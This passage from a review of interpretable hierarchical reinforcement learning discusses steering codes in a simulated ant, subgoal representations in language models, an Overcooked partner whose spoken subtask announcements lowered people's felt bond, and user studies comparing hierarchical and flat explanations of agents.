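The policy could succeed at the task without any particular code meaning "go to blue", because it can choose any combination of eight numbers and might use different codes for the same colour in different places. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore tested the meaning of codes directly in the ant environment. They let the steered ant run with randomly drawn codes, picked out runs in which it visited only one colour, and saved the code active at the time. They then inserted these codes into new episodes.

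One test inserted a code at step 30 in a new layout, when the ant might already be heading for another colour. The ant reached the intended colour in 36% of episodes, compared with 23% without intervention. This test is demanding because the experts in the recordings rarely turned back. The other test activated the code for colour 1 just after the ant had reached colour 0, a sequence absent from its training. Success rose from 10% to 24%.

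The codes passed this direct test of faithfulness in the sense that they changed where the ant went, but they were poor predictions. An observer who read "go to blue" at step 30 and expected the ant to arrive would have been wrong in 64% of episodes.

Clumsiness probably explains little of this. An expert that completes four colours in a row 70% of the time must succeed at each one about 91% of the time, if all are equally hard. The sampling of the codes, which the researchers describe as noisy, may matter more, since an ant can wander onto blue while following a code for something else. Inserting the code for red and counting visits to blue would also help. If those visits rose too, the codes would have less specific effects than their names suggest.

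### What the controllers would explain

A record of active controllers describes the steered agent, but it is less clear how well it describes the original model. The metacontroller stores the code from one step to the next, so it is partly responsible for the persistence. Running the encoder on a finished episode of the unsteered model could produce a plausible list of subgoals, but only after the fact. The encoder uses the end of the episode to interpret the beginning, so the list would not help predict the model's next move.

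The metacontroller also needs good demonstrations. Random mistakes by the experts did little harm to the base model's representation of subgoals, but cleaner recordings made it easier for the metacontroller to compress these subgoals into codes. Recordings of people at work would rarely be that clean.

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that metacontrollers could help people interpret and control much larger models, but warn that their results come from a controlled setting. They did not test tasks with unknown subgoals or ask people to predict the agent's behaviour from its controllers. They also did not compare the codes from different training runs, so the codes' stability is unknown. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists an independent implementation of the metacontroller from late December 2025, but the listing includes no results.

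### Subgoals in language models

Later studies have used other methods to look for similar structure in language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grid mazes and used probes to recover rough maps and plans several steps long from its activations. The longer plans were easier to recover before the model reasoned in writing about its move. Afterwards, the activations mostly reflected the next action.

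Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) got clearer results from steering in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave a coding model lists of two to four subtasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier text, whose combined output represents the next subtask. They could turn this output into a correct English description more than 90% of the time, three tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model began the code for a subtask. When they moved the output into a program in another language, the model wrote code for the original subtask in 96% of the C++ tests and about 87% on average. Another language model judged the matches and accepted partial ones.

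These rates are far higher than the ant's, though the tasks are hardly comparable. The prompt listed every subtask, so the model only had to select one.

The activations continued to represent a subtask while the model wrote the code for it. Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model was not maintaining a goal but repeatedly rereading the task description, comparing it with the code so far and working out what remained. When they changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the description, the model switched to the substituted subtask about 94% of the time. A subgoal that appears in the activations for 30 tokens may therefore have been recomputed at each token, so its persistence does not show that the model is committed to finishing the subtask.

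In all these experiments the researchers knew the subgoals or the destination. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studies language models without known subgoals. The researchers took a model's activations at the end of each sentence of its written reasoning and fitted to these activations a statistical model that switches among a few hidden states. In models with extra training in reasoning, the chance of staying in the same state from one sentence to the next was 77% to 82%, or an average stay of about four to six sentences. The average in the original models was three to five sentences.

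When the researchers shuffled the states, their statistical model predicted the activations less well. This shows that the states describe a real pattern, but the test did not change the language model itself. In a separate experiment, they transferred the recovered dynamics into the original models, which then did better on hard problems. The states also lined up with stages of reasoning, but nobody can score their boundaries as Kobayashi and colleagues could have scored the ant's, because there are no true subgoals to compare them with.

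## An Overcooked partner that announces its subtasks

An agent whose designer supplies its subtasks can report what it is doing in the designer's words, so nobody has to decode its activations or invent names for its options. Researchers can therefore test whether knowing the current subtask helps a person working with the agent. In 2026, two researchers in Rio de Janeiro ran such a test in a cooking game. The agent's announcements did not measurably change the scores, and people who heard them spoken aloud felt less of a bond with the agent.

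### The game and the agent

Overcooked-AI is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to study how well agents work with people. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving area for 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still or "interact" with whatever is in front of it, for example to pick up an onion.

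One of the five kitchens, Counter Circuit, has a counter in the middle. The cooks can carry onions around it, but passing them across is quicker. Passing works only if the other cook picks the onions up, so each cook benefits from knowing what the other is about to do.

Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025), in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, built the Hierarchical Ad Hoc Agent, or HA², for this game. "Ad hoc" means that it must work with unfamiliar partners. An upper level, the manager, picks one of twelve subtasks, and a lower level, the worker, picks the primitive actions. The researchers derived the subtasks from everything that the "interact" action can accomplish. A cook can pick up an onion or a dish from a dispenser or a counter, get soup from a pot or a counter, put an onion, a dish or soup on a counter, put an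 onion in a pot, or serve soup. The twelfth subtask is "unknown".

They trained the worker first, one subtask at a time. It earned 1 point if its next "interact" action completed the subtask and lost 1 point if that action did anything else. They then trained the manager on the game's own reward, ruling out impossible choices such as potting an onion with empty hands.

The manager chooses a subtask at every time step, without waiting for the worker to finish the previous one, because Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that this made training more efficient and improved performance with the computing power they had. In terms of options, every subtask ends after one step. Option-critic's options tend to shrink to that length during training, whereas HA²'s designers chose it. HA² can still spend 20 steps fetching an onion, but only if the manager picks that subtask 20 times in a row.

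### What its developers claimed and measured

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues describe the layer between manager and worker as "fully human interpretable". Anyone who knows the game can understand a subtask like "put onion in pot", but the layer doesn't show why the agent chose it. The researchers warn that both levels are still opaque neural networks, and that this could lead people to trust the agent too much.

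The researchers tested HA² with people online. In each of the five kitchens, each participant played one 80-second round with HA² and one with an agent without a hierarchy. One comparison had 47 participants and used agents trained with an imitation of human players. The other had 24 participants and used agents trained with partners of varying skill. HA² scored at least 18% higher in both comparisons, and people preferred it 58% and 65% of the time. They also rated it as significantly more understandable, cooperative and intelligent.

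The participants never saw which subtask HA² was pursuing, so their ratings are evidence that its behaviour was easier to follow but don't show whether naming the subtasks helps. People may also call a partner understandable because the game went well. Game scores can't fully explain the ratings, though, because agents trained with imitated humans got better ratings than those trained with varied partners, despite generally lower scores.

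### Choosing when to speak

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (XAI means explainable AI), turned HA²'s subtasks into messages for its human partner. They kept the original worker but trained a new manager for Counter Circuit by having it play with a copy of itself. Carroll and colleagues had found that agents trained this way do much worse with human-like partners than with copies of themselves. The new agent may therefore have worked less well with people than the original HA², although every participant played with the same agent.

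In a pilot with eight graduate students, the agent reported every choice the manager made. The students could not keep up, because the manager often switched subtasks even while the agent was steadily getting on with one job. Fernandes and Sardinha therefore restricted the messages to four triggers:

- Blocking: the person is standing on the agent's target or close to its path ("Excuse me, I want to…").
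- Critical path: the subtask is essential for the next soup, such as adding the third onion ("I'll…").
- Distance: the agent has walked a set number of tiles since its last message ("I'm going to…").
- Change: the manager has switched to a new subtask ("Now I'll…").

If several triggers applied at once, a priority order decided between them. After each message, the agent stayed silent for at least six seconds.

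These rules made the messages easier to follow, but they did not make the manager switch subtasks less often. The game ran at ten frames per second, so the manager could choose up to 60 more times in the six seconds before the next message. If it dropped a subtask just after announcing it, the agent could not send a correction until then. The "change" trigger may even tend to send messages when the manager is switching often, since it fires just after the manager has changed its choice.

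The 38 participants each played four 80-second sessions in Counter Circuit. Fourteen got no messages, 14 saw each message for four seconds in a bar at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard the same messages read by their browser's synthetic voice. Everyone filled in a workload questionnaire after each session and rated the agent at the end.

### Scores and improvement

| | No messages | Text | Speech |
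|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score per session | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
| Improvement per session (points) | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

The two groups with messages together averaged 114 points, about half a soup less than the group without messages, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Text and speech led to similar scores, and participants found neither significantly more demanding than the other.

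The study was too small to show that messages make no difference. Judging by the averages and spreads that Fernandes and Sardinha report, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of messages on scores runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4. If messages changed scores by half a standard deviation, or about 11 points, a study of this size would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it. The researchers acknowledge that they could reliably detect only large effects and call the work exploratory.

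The participants were also unusually experienced with video games. They rated their familiarity at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 84% played at least once a week. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that many of them worked out for themselves that they should pass onions across the counter, so the messages would have added little. Whether novices would benefit more is an open question.

People who received messages improved faster, by 9.3 points per session compared with 4.6, but this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.087). An earlier three-page version of the study, which Fernandes and Sardinha published in May 2026, gives 5.4 points for the group without messages and a p-value of 0.158. The trend is evidently sensitive to small changes in the analysis.

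The researchers suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent. Judging by the group averages, however, people with messages seem to have been mainly catching up. A straight line fitted to the scores rises from about 100 to 128 points with messages, and from about 118 to 132 without. By the last session, the speech group matched the group without messages, while the text group remained slightly behind. The messages may have distracted people at first, or the groups may have differed in skill by chance. A practice round without messages would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

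### The drop in felt bond

The clearest result was for "bond", part of a questionnaire about the working relationship between a person and a machine. On a scale from 1 to 7, bond averaged 3.23 with speech and 4.65 without messages. Because the researchers compared the three groups on 13 scales, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 13 and required a p-value below 0.0038. Only bond met this threshold, with p = 0.003. The speech group differed significantly from both other groups, but the text group did not differ significantly from the group without messages.

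This result calls for caution. Only ten participants heard speech, and the synthetic voice varied with the browser and operating system. An unpleasant voice could lower the ratings by itself, as Fernandes and Sardinha point out. The version from May describes the same 38 participants but reported no significant effects on any of these ratings, and the full version doesn't explain why the result changed. The researchers had added a question to the questionnaire, which shifted the numbering of the others, so they may have corrected the scoring, but this is a guess.

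Fernandes and Sardinha attribute the drop to how the manager works. Text at the bottom of a screen is easy to overlook during a fast game, and several participants did not notice the messages until the later sessions. Speech is much harder to miss. When a human partner says "I'm going to serve the soup", we take it as a commitment and plan around it. But the manager has only chosen "serve soup" for the current step, and it may choose something else a tenth of a second later. The agent then appears to break its word, and the researchers think people feel this as a breach of the partnership.

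### From an announced subtask to the next action

The announcements are faithful in the narrow sense that when the manager picks "serve soup", the worker acts on that subtask at that step. But a partner needs to know what the agent will do over the next few seconds.

Suppose that the manager keeps its current subtask with the same probability q at every step. The chance that it keeps the subtask for k more steps without a break is then q^k:

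| Chance of keeping the subtask at each step | Still unchanged after 1 second | Still unchanged after 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

These probabilities are invented, and a real manager's choices would depend on the state of the kitchen. Some switches would also be harmless, such as taking an onion from the counter instead of the dispenser. Still, a manager that is very likely to keep its subtask at each step may often abandon it before its partner can use the announcement.

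Fernandes and Sardinha do not report how often the agent carried out the subtask it had announced. This would be easy to measure, because every named subtask in HA² ends with a particular "interact" action. Researchers could check whether the agent's first "interact" after each announcement completed the announced subtask. If it did so 95% of the time, broken announcements would be an unlikely cause of the drop in bond, whereas a rate of 50% would make them a strong candidate.

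The participants' comments only partly support the proposed cause. One person noticed in the last two sessions that the agent kept announcing one thing and doing another, and began to watch its actions instead of relying on its messages. But this person was in the text group, where the bond did not fall significantly. The speech-group participants who are quoted had other complaints. One felt that the agent got in the way more with every session, another had no way to tell it to act differently, and a third wanted it to notice human mistakes and suggest what to do. An agent that keeps changing its plan might well get in the way more often, but these frustrations could lower the bond even if the agent always did what it announced.

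The experiment cannot show whether broken commitments caused the lower ratings in the speech group, because all three groups played with the same manager, which chose afresh at every step. The groups differed only in whether and how people received the messages.

### A partner that finished each job

An earlier study, in which the agent did finish what it announced, found the opposite effect on people's feelings. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, had people build a house in Minecraft with an agent that gathered materials and crafted tools. The researchers wrote the agent's hierarchical policy by hand as two small decision trees. One tree inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the agent's next job, such as chopping birch wood. People saw no explanation, a short status phrase stating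 what the agent had decided, or the two trees.

In a first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it every two minutes. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand how the agent made decisions. But only the trees significantly improved their predictions of what the agent would do next, perhaps because a status phrase names only the current subtask.

In a second experiment, 30 people each built the house three times with the agent, once with each kind of explanation and once without any. The researchers classed 13 of them as novices and 17 as experts, based on how long each had taken to build it alone. Even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. The novices finished sooner with the status phrase than with the trees or no explanation. The experts took longer when they had explanations, and Paleja and colleagues suggest that reading them took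 more attention than it saved. The lower scores among experienced gamers in Overcooked are consistent with this, although general gaming experience is not the same as speed at a particular game.

Participants felt closer to the Minecraft agent when it gave either kind of explanation, and they rated the working alliance higher with the trees than with no explanation. According to Paleja and colleagues' supplement, the agent finished each job before choosing the next, and it teleported to its target if it hadn't reached it within nine seconds. So someone who read that the agent was chopping birch wood could count on it to get the wood.

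This contrast fits Fernandes and Sardinha's proposed explanation but supports it only weakly, because the studies differ in many other ways. The Minecraft agent was an assistant rather than an equal partner, its explanations appeared only on screen, and each participant could compare all three versions. In Overcooked, on-screen messages did not significantly change the bond either.

*Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023), another Overcooked experiment, also found that displaying an agent's intentions did no harm to the relationship. It divided 60 people into two groups, only one of which could see a planning agent's intentions on screen. That group trusted the agent more and gave it more credit for the team's results, but the working alliance and the scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Speech is therefore still a possible cause of the drop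 in bond, whether or not the agent does what it announces.

Announcements also don't help people who want the agent to behave differently, as one participant in the speech group did. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, let some of their 50 participants edit an Overcooked agent's decision tree between games. Teams did better when people could edit the tree than when they could only read it. However, agents run by opaque networks were easier to train and led to better results, and all the learned agents did worse than a simple collaborative strategy written by hand.

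### An experiment that would test the cause

To test whether broken announcements lower the bond, researchers would have to vary how long the manager keeps to a subtask. Fernandes and Sardinha recommend a longer "commitment horizon" to improve the agent, and the same change could serve as the test. A committed manager would wait for the worker to complete each subtask before choosing another. It would also need a time limit, in case the person blocked the worker.

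Other Overcooked agents already commit to a skill for several steps. *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration* (Loo, Gong and Meghjani, 2023) describes a manager that keeps each lower-level policy for a random period of 20 to 40 steps. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) argues that random endings make it harder to adapt to a partner, and its agent instead learns when to end each skill. Neither agent's skills have names, so researchers could borrow the timing but would still need HA²'s subtasks for the announcements.

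The experiment would need four groups. Two would play with a manager that chooses at every step and two with a committed manager, and in each pair the agent would speak to one group and stay silent with the other. If broken announcements cause the drop in the bond, speech should lower it much less with the committed manager. If people simply dislike the voice or the interruptions, speech should lower it about equally with both managers. The silent groups are necessary because commitment also changes how the agent plays, and an agent that keeps walking towards a blocked pot may annoy its partner even if it never speaks.

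A further comparison could change only the accuracy of the agent's messages. Both groups would play with the committed manager and hear the same voice, but in one group a third of the announcements would name a plausible subtask that the agent was not pursuing. If the bond fell in that group, the false announcements would be the cause. The researchers would have to tell participants about the deception afterwards, as did Paleja and colleagues, who revealed that their three supposedly different Minecraft agents were all the same.

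If commitment removed the whole 1.42-point drop, the four-group experiment would need roughly 14 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If commitment only halved the drop, the experiment would need about 54 per group, or more than 200 people in all, for the same chance. Both estimates assume that ratings vary about as much as they did in the original study.

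## Hierarchical and flat explanations compared on people

Everyone who received messages in the Overcooked experiment heard about the same subtasks, so the experiment could not show whether explaining an agent's behaviour in larger units helps people understand it better. The most direct comparison so far is *HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, September 2026), which tested hierarchical explanations of a robot's behaviour against flat ones and against no explanation. People preferred the hierarchical explanations, but neither kind measurably improved their predictions.

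### A robot that decides whom to address

The robot takes part in conversations with two or three people. When it speaks, it decides whether to address one person or the whole group and which of five kinds of remark to make, which gives ten combinations. Questions and statements open a topic, while acknowledgements, follow-up questions and answers continue one.

The flat version of the robot's neural network chooses among all ten combinations at once. The hierarchical version splits the decision into three choices and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 to addressing the group, 0.8 to continuing the topic if it addresses the group, and 0.5 to asking a follow-up question if it does both. The probability of asking the group a follow-up question is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.28. The robot picks the combination with the highest product.

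Neither network outputs reasons, so the researchers trained decision trees to imitate the networks, one tree for the flat network and one for each choice in the hierarchical network. A language model, GPT-5.4, then turned the path through the tree or trees into about 150 words of plain English.

The hierarchical and flat explanations had the same two headings, one for whom the robot addressed and one for what it said. Participants therefore didn't see the hierarchical decision laid out step by step, and the explanations differed mainly in their reasons. Some of these reasons were not in the trees. For example, one reason in a flat explanation was that the conversation had not become repetitive, but nothing on the path through the tree measures repetition. Nigro and colleagues give no figure for how often the trees agree with the networks.

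### Preference without better prediction

Twenty people recruited online watched 14 short clips of the robot talking to two people. For six clips, they rated an explanation of the robot's behaviour, which was hierarchical for three clips and flat for the other three. Another four clips stopped just before the robot spoke. Participants read an explanation of its decision with the decision blanked out, then guessed whom it would address and what kind of remark it would make. For the last four clips, they guessed without an explanation, then saw a hierarchical and a flat explanation side by side and chose the one that better fitted the robot's behaviour.

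| Outcome | Hierarchical | Flat | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanations | 3.59 | 3.34 | No |
| Clarity, usefulness and coherence (1 to 5) | 4.28 | 4.18 | No |
| Times chosen, out of 80 | 45 | 23 | Yes (p = 0.014) |
| Accuracy of predictions | not reported | not reported | No |

In the other 12 side-by-side comparisons, participants found both explanations acceptable seven times and neither acceptable five times. Their predictions were about as accurate without any explanation as with either kind. According to the paper's abstract, participants rated the hierarchical explanations as more helpful, but the only evidence of a difference is in the side-by-side choices.

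The contrast between the preference and satisfaction results may not mean much. A small study can detect a difference more easily when people compare two explanations of the same clip, because the comparison doesn't depend on how generously each person rates or how clear the clip is. The satisfaction scores also leaned towards the hierarchical explanations.

The prediction result is weak evidence too. Each participant made only two predictions with each kind of explanation, for a total of 40 per kind. Even if they had been right 60% of the time with hierarchical explanations and 40% with flat ones, a simple test that treated the predictions as independent would not have found a significant difference. Nigro and colleagues suggest that the task was hard because several remarks were often equally plausible. They also suggest that an explanation can make people feel they understand a robot before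 it helps them predict what the robot will do.

The robot's dialogue model is a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. It learned from labelled conversations, using categories the researchers supplied, and it does not learn options. An option joins many decisions into one stretch of behaviour, but this model's hierarchy divides a single decision into three choices about the same remark, none of which commits the robot to anything afterwards.

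We therefore can't tell from the study whether options help people. But it does give us reason to be careful with evidence based on opinions, since people may prefer explanations based on a hierarchy without being able to predict any better. Several older studies of larger units measured only people's opinions. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 people compared sample explanations and preferred those about an agent's strategy to those about single actions. In a study by Peng and colleagues, most participants said that a condensed account of a whole text game made the agent's goals easier to understand than an explanation of every step did.

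*A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021) came closer to measuring prediction. Participants received every step of an agent's route, one step chosen as a subgoal, or one random step. The subgoal made a better explanation than the random step. But the researchers asked participants whether they could predict the route rather than having them predict it.

### Videos of skills

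Skills learned by an agent are closer to options than the robot's categories are. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, tested three ways of explaining an Atari agent with videos of its past behaviour:

- The similarity explanation finds past moments that resemble the present one and shows what the agent did next. Participants saw two five-second clips.
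- The skill explanation works out which skill the agent is using and shows an earlier example of it. The clip can begin before the moment in question, and its length depends on the skill.
- The plan explanation adds a person's written description of the skill to the video.

The agents did not use options. A clustering method divided their recorded behaviour into skills afterwards, using the activations of their neural networks. With the skill explanation, the study therefore tests whether people like to see behaviour in larger units, but the agents never selected those units or committed to them.

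In the study, 26 university students rated video explanations of agents playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, along with two kinds of saliency map. On a scale from 1 to 5, the plan explanation averaged 4.0, the similarity explanation 3.5, the skill explanation 3.3 and each kind of saliency map 2.5. In direct comparisons, participants chose the video explanations over the saliency maps 83% of the time on average.

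The important comparison for options is between the skill and similarity explanations, because both are videos but only the skill explanation is organised around skills. Organising the video this way brought no clear benefit. The skill explanation had a slightly lower average rating, and most people had no preference between the two. When asked which gave them a better understanding of the agent, 33% chose the similarity explanation and 17% chose the skill explanation.

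Written descriptions made a larger difference. The plan explanation beat the similarity explanation by 67% to 17%. Its advantage seems to come from the descriptions, which a person had to write after watching the skills.

These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which is impossible with 26 answers. Fewer people must have judged each pair, probably very few and perhaps as few as six.

### People liked skills that were hardly distinct

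Towers also checked whether examples of the same skill resembled one another. He adapted the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find similar stretches in two DNA sequences. His version finds the best match between two sequences of actions, adding a point for each action they share in order and subtracting a point for each action skipped. Dividing the result by the length of the shorter sequence gives a score between 0 and 1. For example, "left, left, left, right, left, left" and five lefts in a row share five actions, and skipping the "right" subtracts a point, so the score is (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8.

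If skills are distinct, examples of the same skill should score as more similar to each other than to examples of other skills. Towers tested this on a Breakout agent, using three skills he had labelled by hand, such as "moves left to hit the ball", and four skills found by the clustering method. The hand-labelled skills averaged 0.53 against themselves and 0.37 against one another. The discovered skills averaged 0.60 and 0.52, a gap about half as large, and two of the four were more similar to another skill than to themselves. The discovered skills also ranged in length from a single action to several hundred.

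The score can miss skills that share a purpose, because an agent can reach the same place through different actions. The clustering method ignored actions, so it could have found such skills. Participants still rated explanations built on the skills it did find well above saliency maps. As Towers points out, the survey could not show whether the explanations worked, because it never tested people's understanding. Even the item on prediction asked only whether participants agreed that they could predict the next action.

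### Places the agent has to pass

A summary can also use larger units without dividing behaviour into skills. *TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) summarises a policy by its landmarks, which are facts that become true at some point in every run that reaches the goal. In the paper's example, an assistant plans a trip to the airport with many alternatives in case of delays. The summary might list station 1, the shuttle station, the airport, gate 10 and the plane, in that order.

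A fact f is a landmark of a policy if every sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_g that the policy can produce from the start to a goal state contains at least one state in which f is true. If the traveller sometimes uses the north shuttle gate and sometimes the south one, being at the airport is a landmark, but being at either gate is not. Being in a taxi may be a landmark of one policy but not of another that uses the bus. The method also finds which landmarks must come before others.

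Sreedharan and colleagues proved that every fact their method finds is a true landmark of the policy, which is a stronger guarantee than a name based on watching a few episodes can offer. The method needs a model of the environment and a designer to supply the facts in readable form, but it can then describe a policy much more briefly. In one set of benchmark problems, policies covered 3,973 reachable states on average but had only about six landmarks, not counting facts that were already true at the start or part of the goal.

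The definition is strict, so a rare accident can disqualify a landmark. In the four-rooms maze, if an agent heading for the east doorway accidentally slipped through the south one even once in a million runs, the east doorway would no longer be a landmark. "East or south doorway" might still be one, and the theory allows such combinations, but the researchers searched only for single facts. If moves never went astray, a fixed policy would always take the same path and every cell on it would be a landmark, so the summary would be as long as the list of moves.

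To test whether people find landmarks natural, the study described a travel or delivery policy to 60 people online and asked them to pick four of 13 facts as subgoals for a summary. It excluded people who got either of two factual questions about the policy wrong. The remaining 41 made 164 choices, of which 125, or 76%, were landmarks. Random selection would have produced landmarks about 46% of the time in the travel task and 38% in the delivery task, and the preference was statistically significant in both.

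This is good evidence that landmarks resemble the subgoals people would choose for a summary. It doesn't show that reading such a summary helps anyone, because no participant had to use one. *Are We On The Same Page?* (2020) has the same limitation. Its hierarchical explanation method for human-robot teams matched 51 of 54 human responses. This shows that the method learned people's preferences, but not that explanations based on those preferences helped people predict what a robot would do.

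Landmarks and skill videos also show that explanations in larger units don't require an agent with options. *State2Explanation* (2023) forms larger units by merging explanations of consecutive, similar steps. If larger units help people, designers could add them to an ordinary agent. The case for learned options would then depend on their faithfulness, since a skill found by clustering only describes what the agent has already done.

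### How well confidence tracks accuracy

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of objective test that the thesis's first survey lacked, in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL means explainable reinforcement learning). They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of what one of the agents was doing, and had to identify that agent's goal. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

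Each of the 100 participants answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, which makes 400 answers per kind. After each set of four, they rated their confidence, how easy the goals were to identify and how well they had understood. The ratings in the table are averages on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Correct goal | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
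| Video of what the agent did at a similar moment | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Summary of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People felt that they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but with the description they did little better than guessing. The highest-rated explanation also led to the highest accuracy, but the reward summary had the lowest ratings and the second-highest accuracy. With the reward summary, people recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life about half the time, probably because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. They did only slightly better than chance on the other three agents.

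Participants also rated their confidence in every answer. With the videos, 31% of answers marked "unconfident" were right, compared with 60% of those marked "very confident". With the next-action description, participants were confident or very confident in 220 of 400 answers, but only about 28% of these were right. Across participants, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy was 0.16, so confidence accounted for less than 3% of the variance in accuracy.

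None of the four explanations was hierarchical, so the study doesn't directly compare larger units with smaller ones. The two that covered more of the agent's future behaviour did best, which suggests that people recognise a goal more easily from a stretch of behaviour than from one action. But these two also differed from the others in medium and content, and a video lets people watch the agent pursue its goal. The study did not include the skill or plan explanations, so we still don't know whether those help people identify a goal.

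### The outcome that options need to improve

Preference, satisfaction and prediction measure different things. Preference measures which of two explanations people would rather have, but the preferred one may still be poor. Satisfaction measures how good an explanation seems to its reader. A fluent explanation can score well on both even if its reasons are wrong, because readers usually can't check them. Prediction is the only one of the three that researchers can compare with what the agent actually does.

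To show that options make agents easier to understand, a study has to measure an improvement in how well people predict, judge or work with the agent. People who merely like the explanations could be overconfident, as many were in the Ms. Pac-Man study, and might trust an agent when they should intervene. Satisfaction should be an additional requirement, because people may ignore an accurate explanation that they find confusing.

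Evidence from user studies is scarce. Towers and colleagues cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) shows how to measure people's satisfaction with an explanation separately from their ability to predict the agent. Participants rated their satisfaction and predicted the agent's next action, earning two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer. A guess therefore earns more on average than "I don't know" only if it has a better than even chance of being right, which gives people a reason to admit that they don't know.

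How far ahead people have to predict also matters for options. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) distinguishes between predicting an agent's next action, its goal for the next handful of actions and its overall goal. Options mainly concern the second of these, but Nigro and colleagues tested predictions of the next decision, and the Ms. Pac-Man study tested predictions of the overall goal.

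The middle level is hard to test on an ordinary agent because researchers have no agreed way to establish the agent's true subgoal. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that researchers might have to select moments and label them by hand. Testing is easier with an agent that commits to its options, because researchers can record which option is running and where it ends, then check people's predictions against that record. An agent that chooses again at every step, as the Overcooked partner did, may never stay with one option long enough for people to predict it.

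## Joint exploration options for teams of agents

In a team, each agent may be running its own option, and the result depends on the combination. Two agents that have to push a heavy box together can't move it if one follows "push the box east" while the other follows "go to the switch".

Researchers can let each agent learn its own individual options and then train the team to coordinate only which options its members choose, so that the combinations work well. Alternatively, several agents can learn a joint option, which specifies what all of them do and when they have finished as a group. "Go to the box" is an individual option because one agent can start and finish it alone. "Push the box through the gate" is a joint option if moving the box takes two agents.

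Researchers developed the joint options in this section to help teams explore. One of the papers also claims that options improve interpretability, but neither its experiments nor the works it cites support this.

### Skills that each agent learns for itself

Yang, Borovikov and Zha (2019), in *Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery*, trained teams of three to play a simplified ball game against scripted opponents. Each player picks one of four skills, keeps it for ten steps and then picks again. The upper level learns from the team's results, and the lower level learns from the reward

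α · (team reward) + (1 − α) · p(z | τ).

Here τ is the player's path over the ten steps and z is the skill it was using. A second network, the decoder, predicts the skill from the path, and p(z | τ) is the probability it assigns to z. Players therefore get more reward when their skills are easy to tell apart. α starts at 1 and drops by 0.01, to a minimum of 0.6, whenever the team wins more than 70% of its evaluation games. The fully trained teams won only 46% of their games, so α may not have fallen far.

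Yang and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to decode the skill from the behaviour, which, as with single agents, does not mean that a person could name it. But the researchers also counted what happened under each skill in 100 test games:

- Skill 0 mostly moved up the field to begin an attack.
- Skill 1 took the most shots.
- Skill 2 concentrated on stealing the ball, and players used it mainly when the opponents had possession.
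- Skill 3 scored the most goals.

These counts come from only one trained team. With eight skills, three specialised in shots and rebounds and two in steals, so doubling the number of skills did not double the number of recognisable jobs.

The players also learned to combine skills, for example by keeping one player in defence while the other two attacked. A coach could assign roles with little effect on how often the team won. Teams won 43% of games with one player assigned to defend throughout and 45% with one assigned to attack throughout. Both are within the margin of error of the usual 46%.

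Each of these skills belongs to a single player. Yang and colleagues state in a footnote that they left out skills involving coordination between two or more agents. They also removed all information about other players from the decoder's input, so a skill such as "stay close to the teammate with the ball" would have been hard to recognise.

### What individual options can miss

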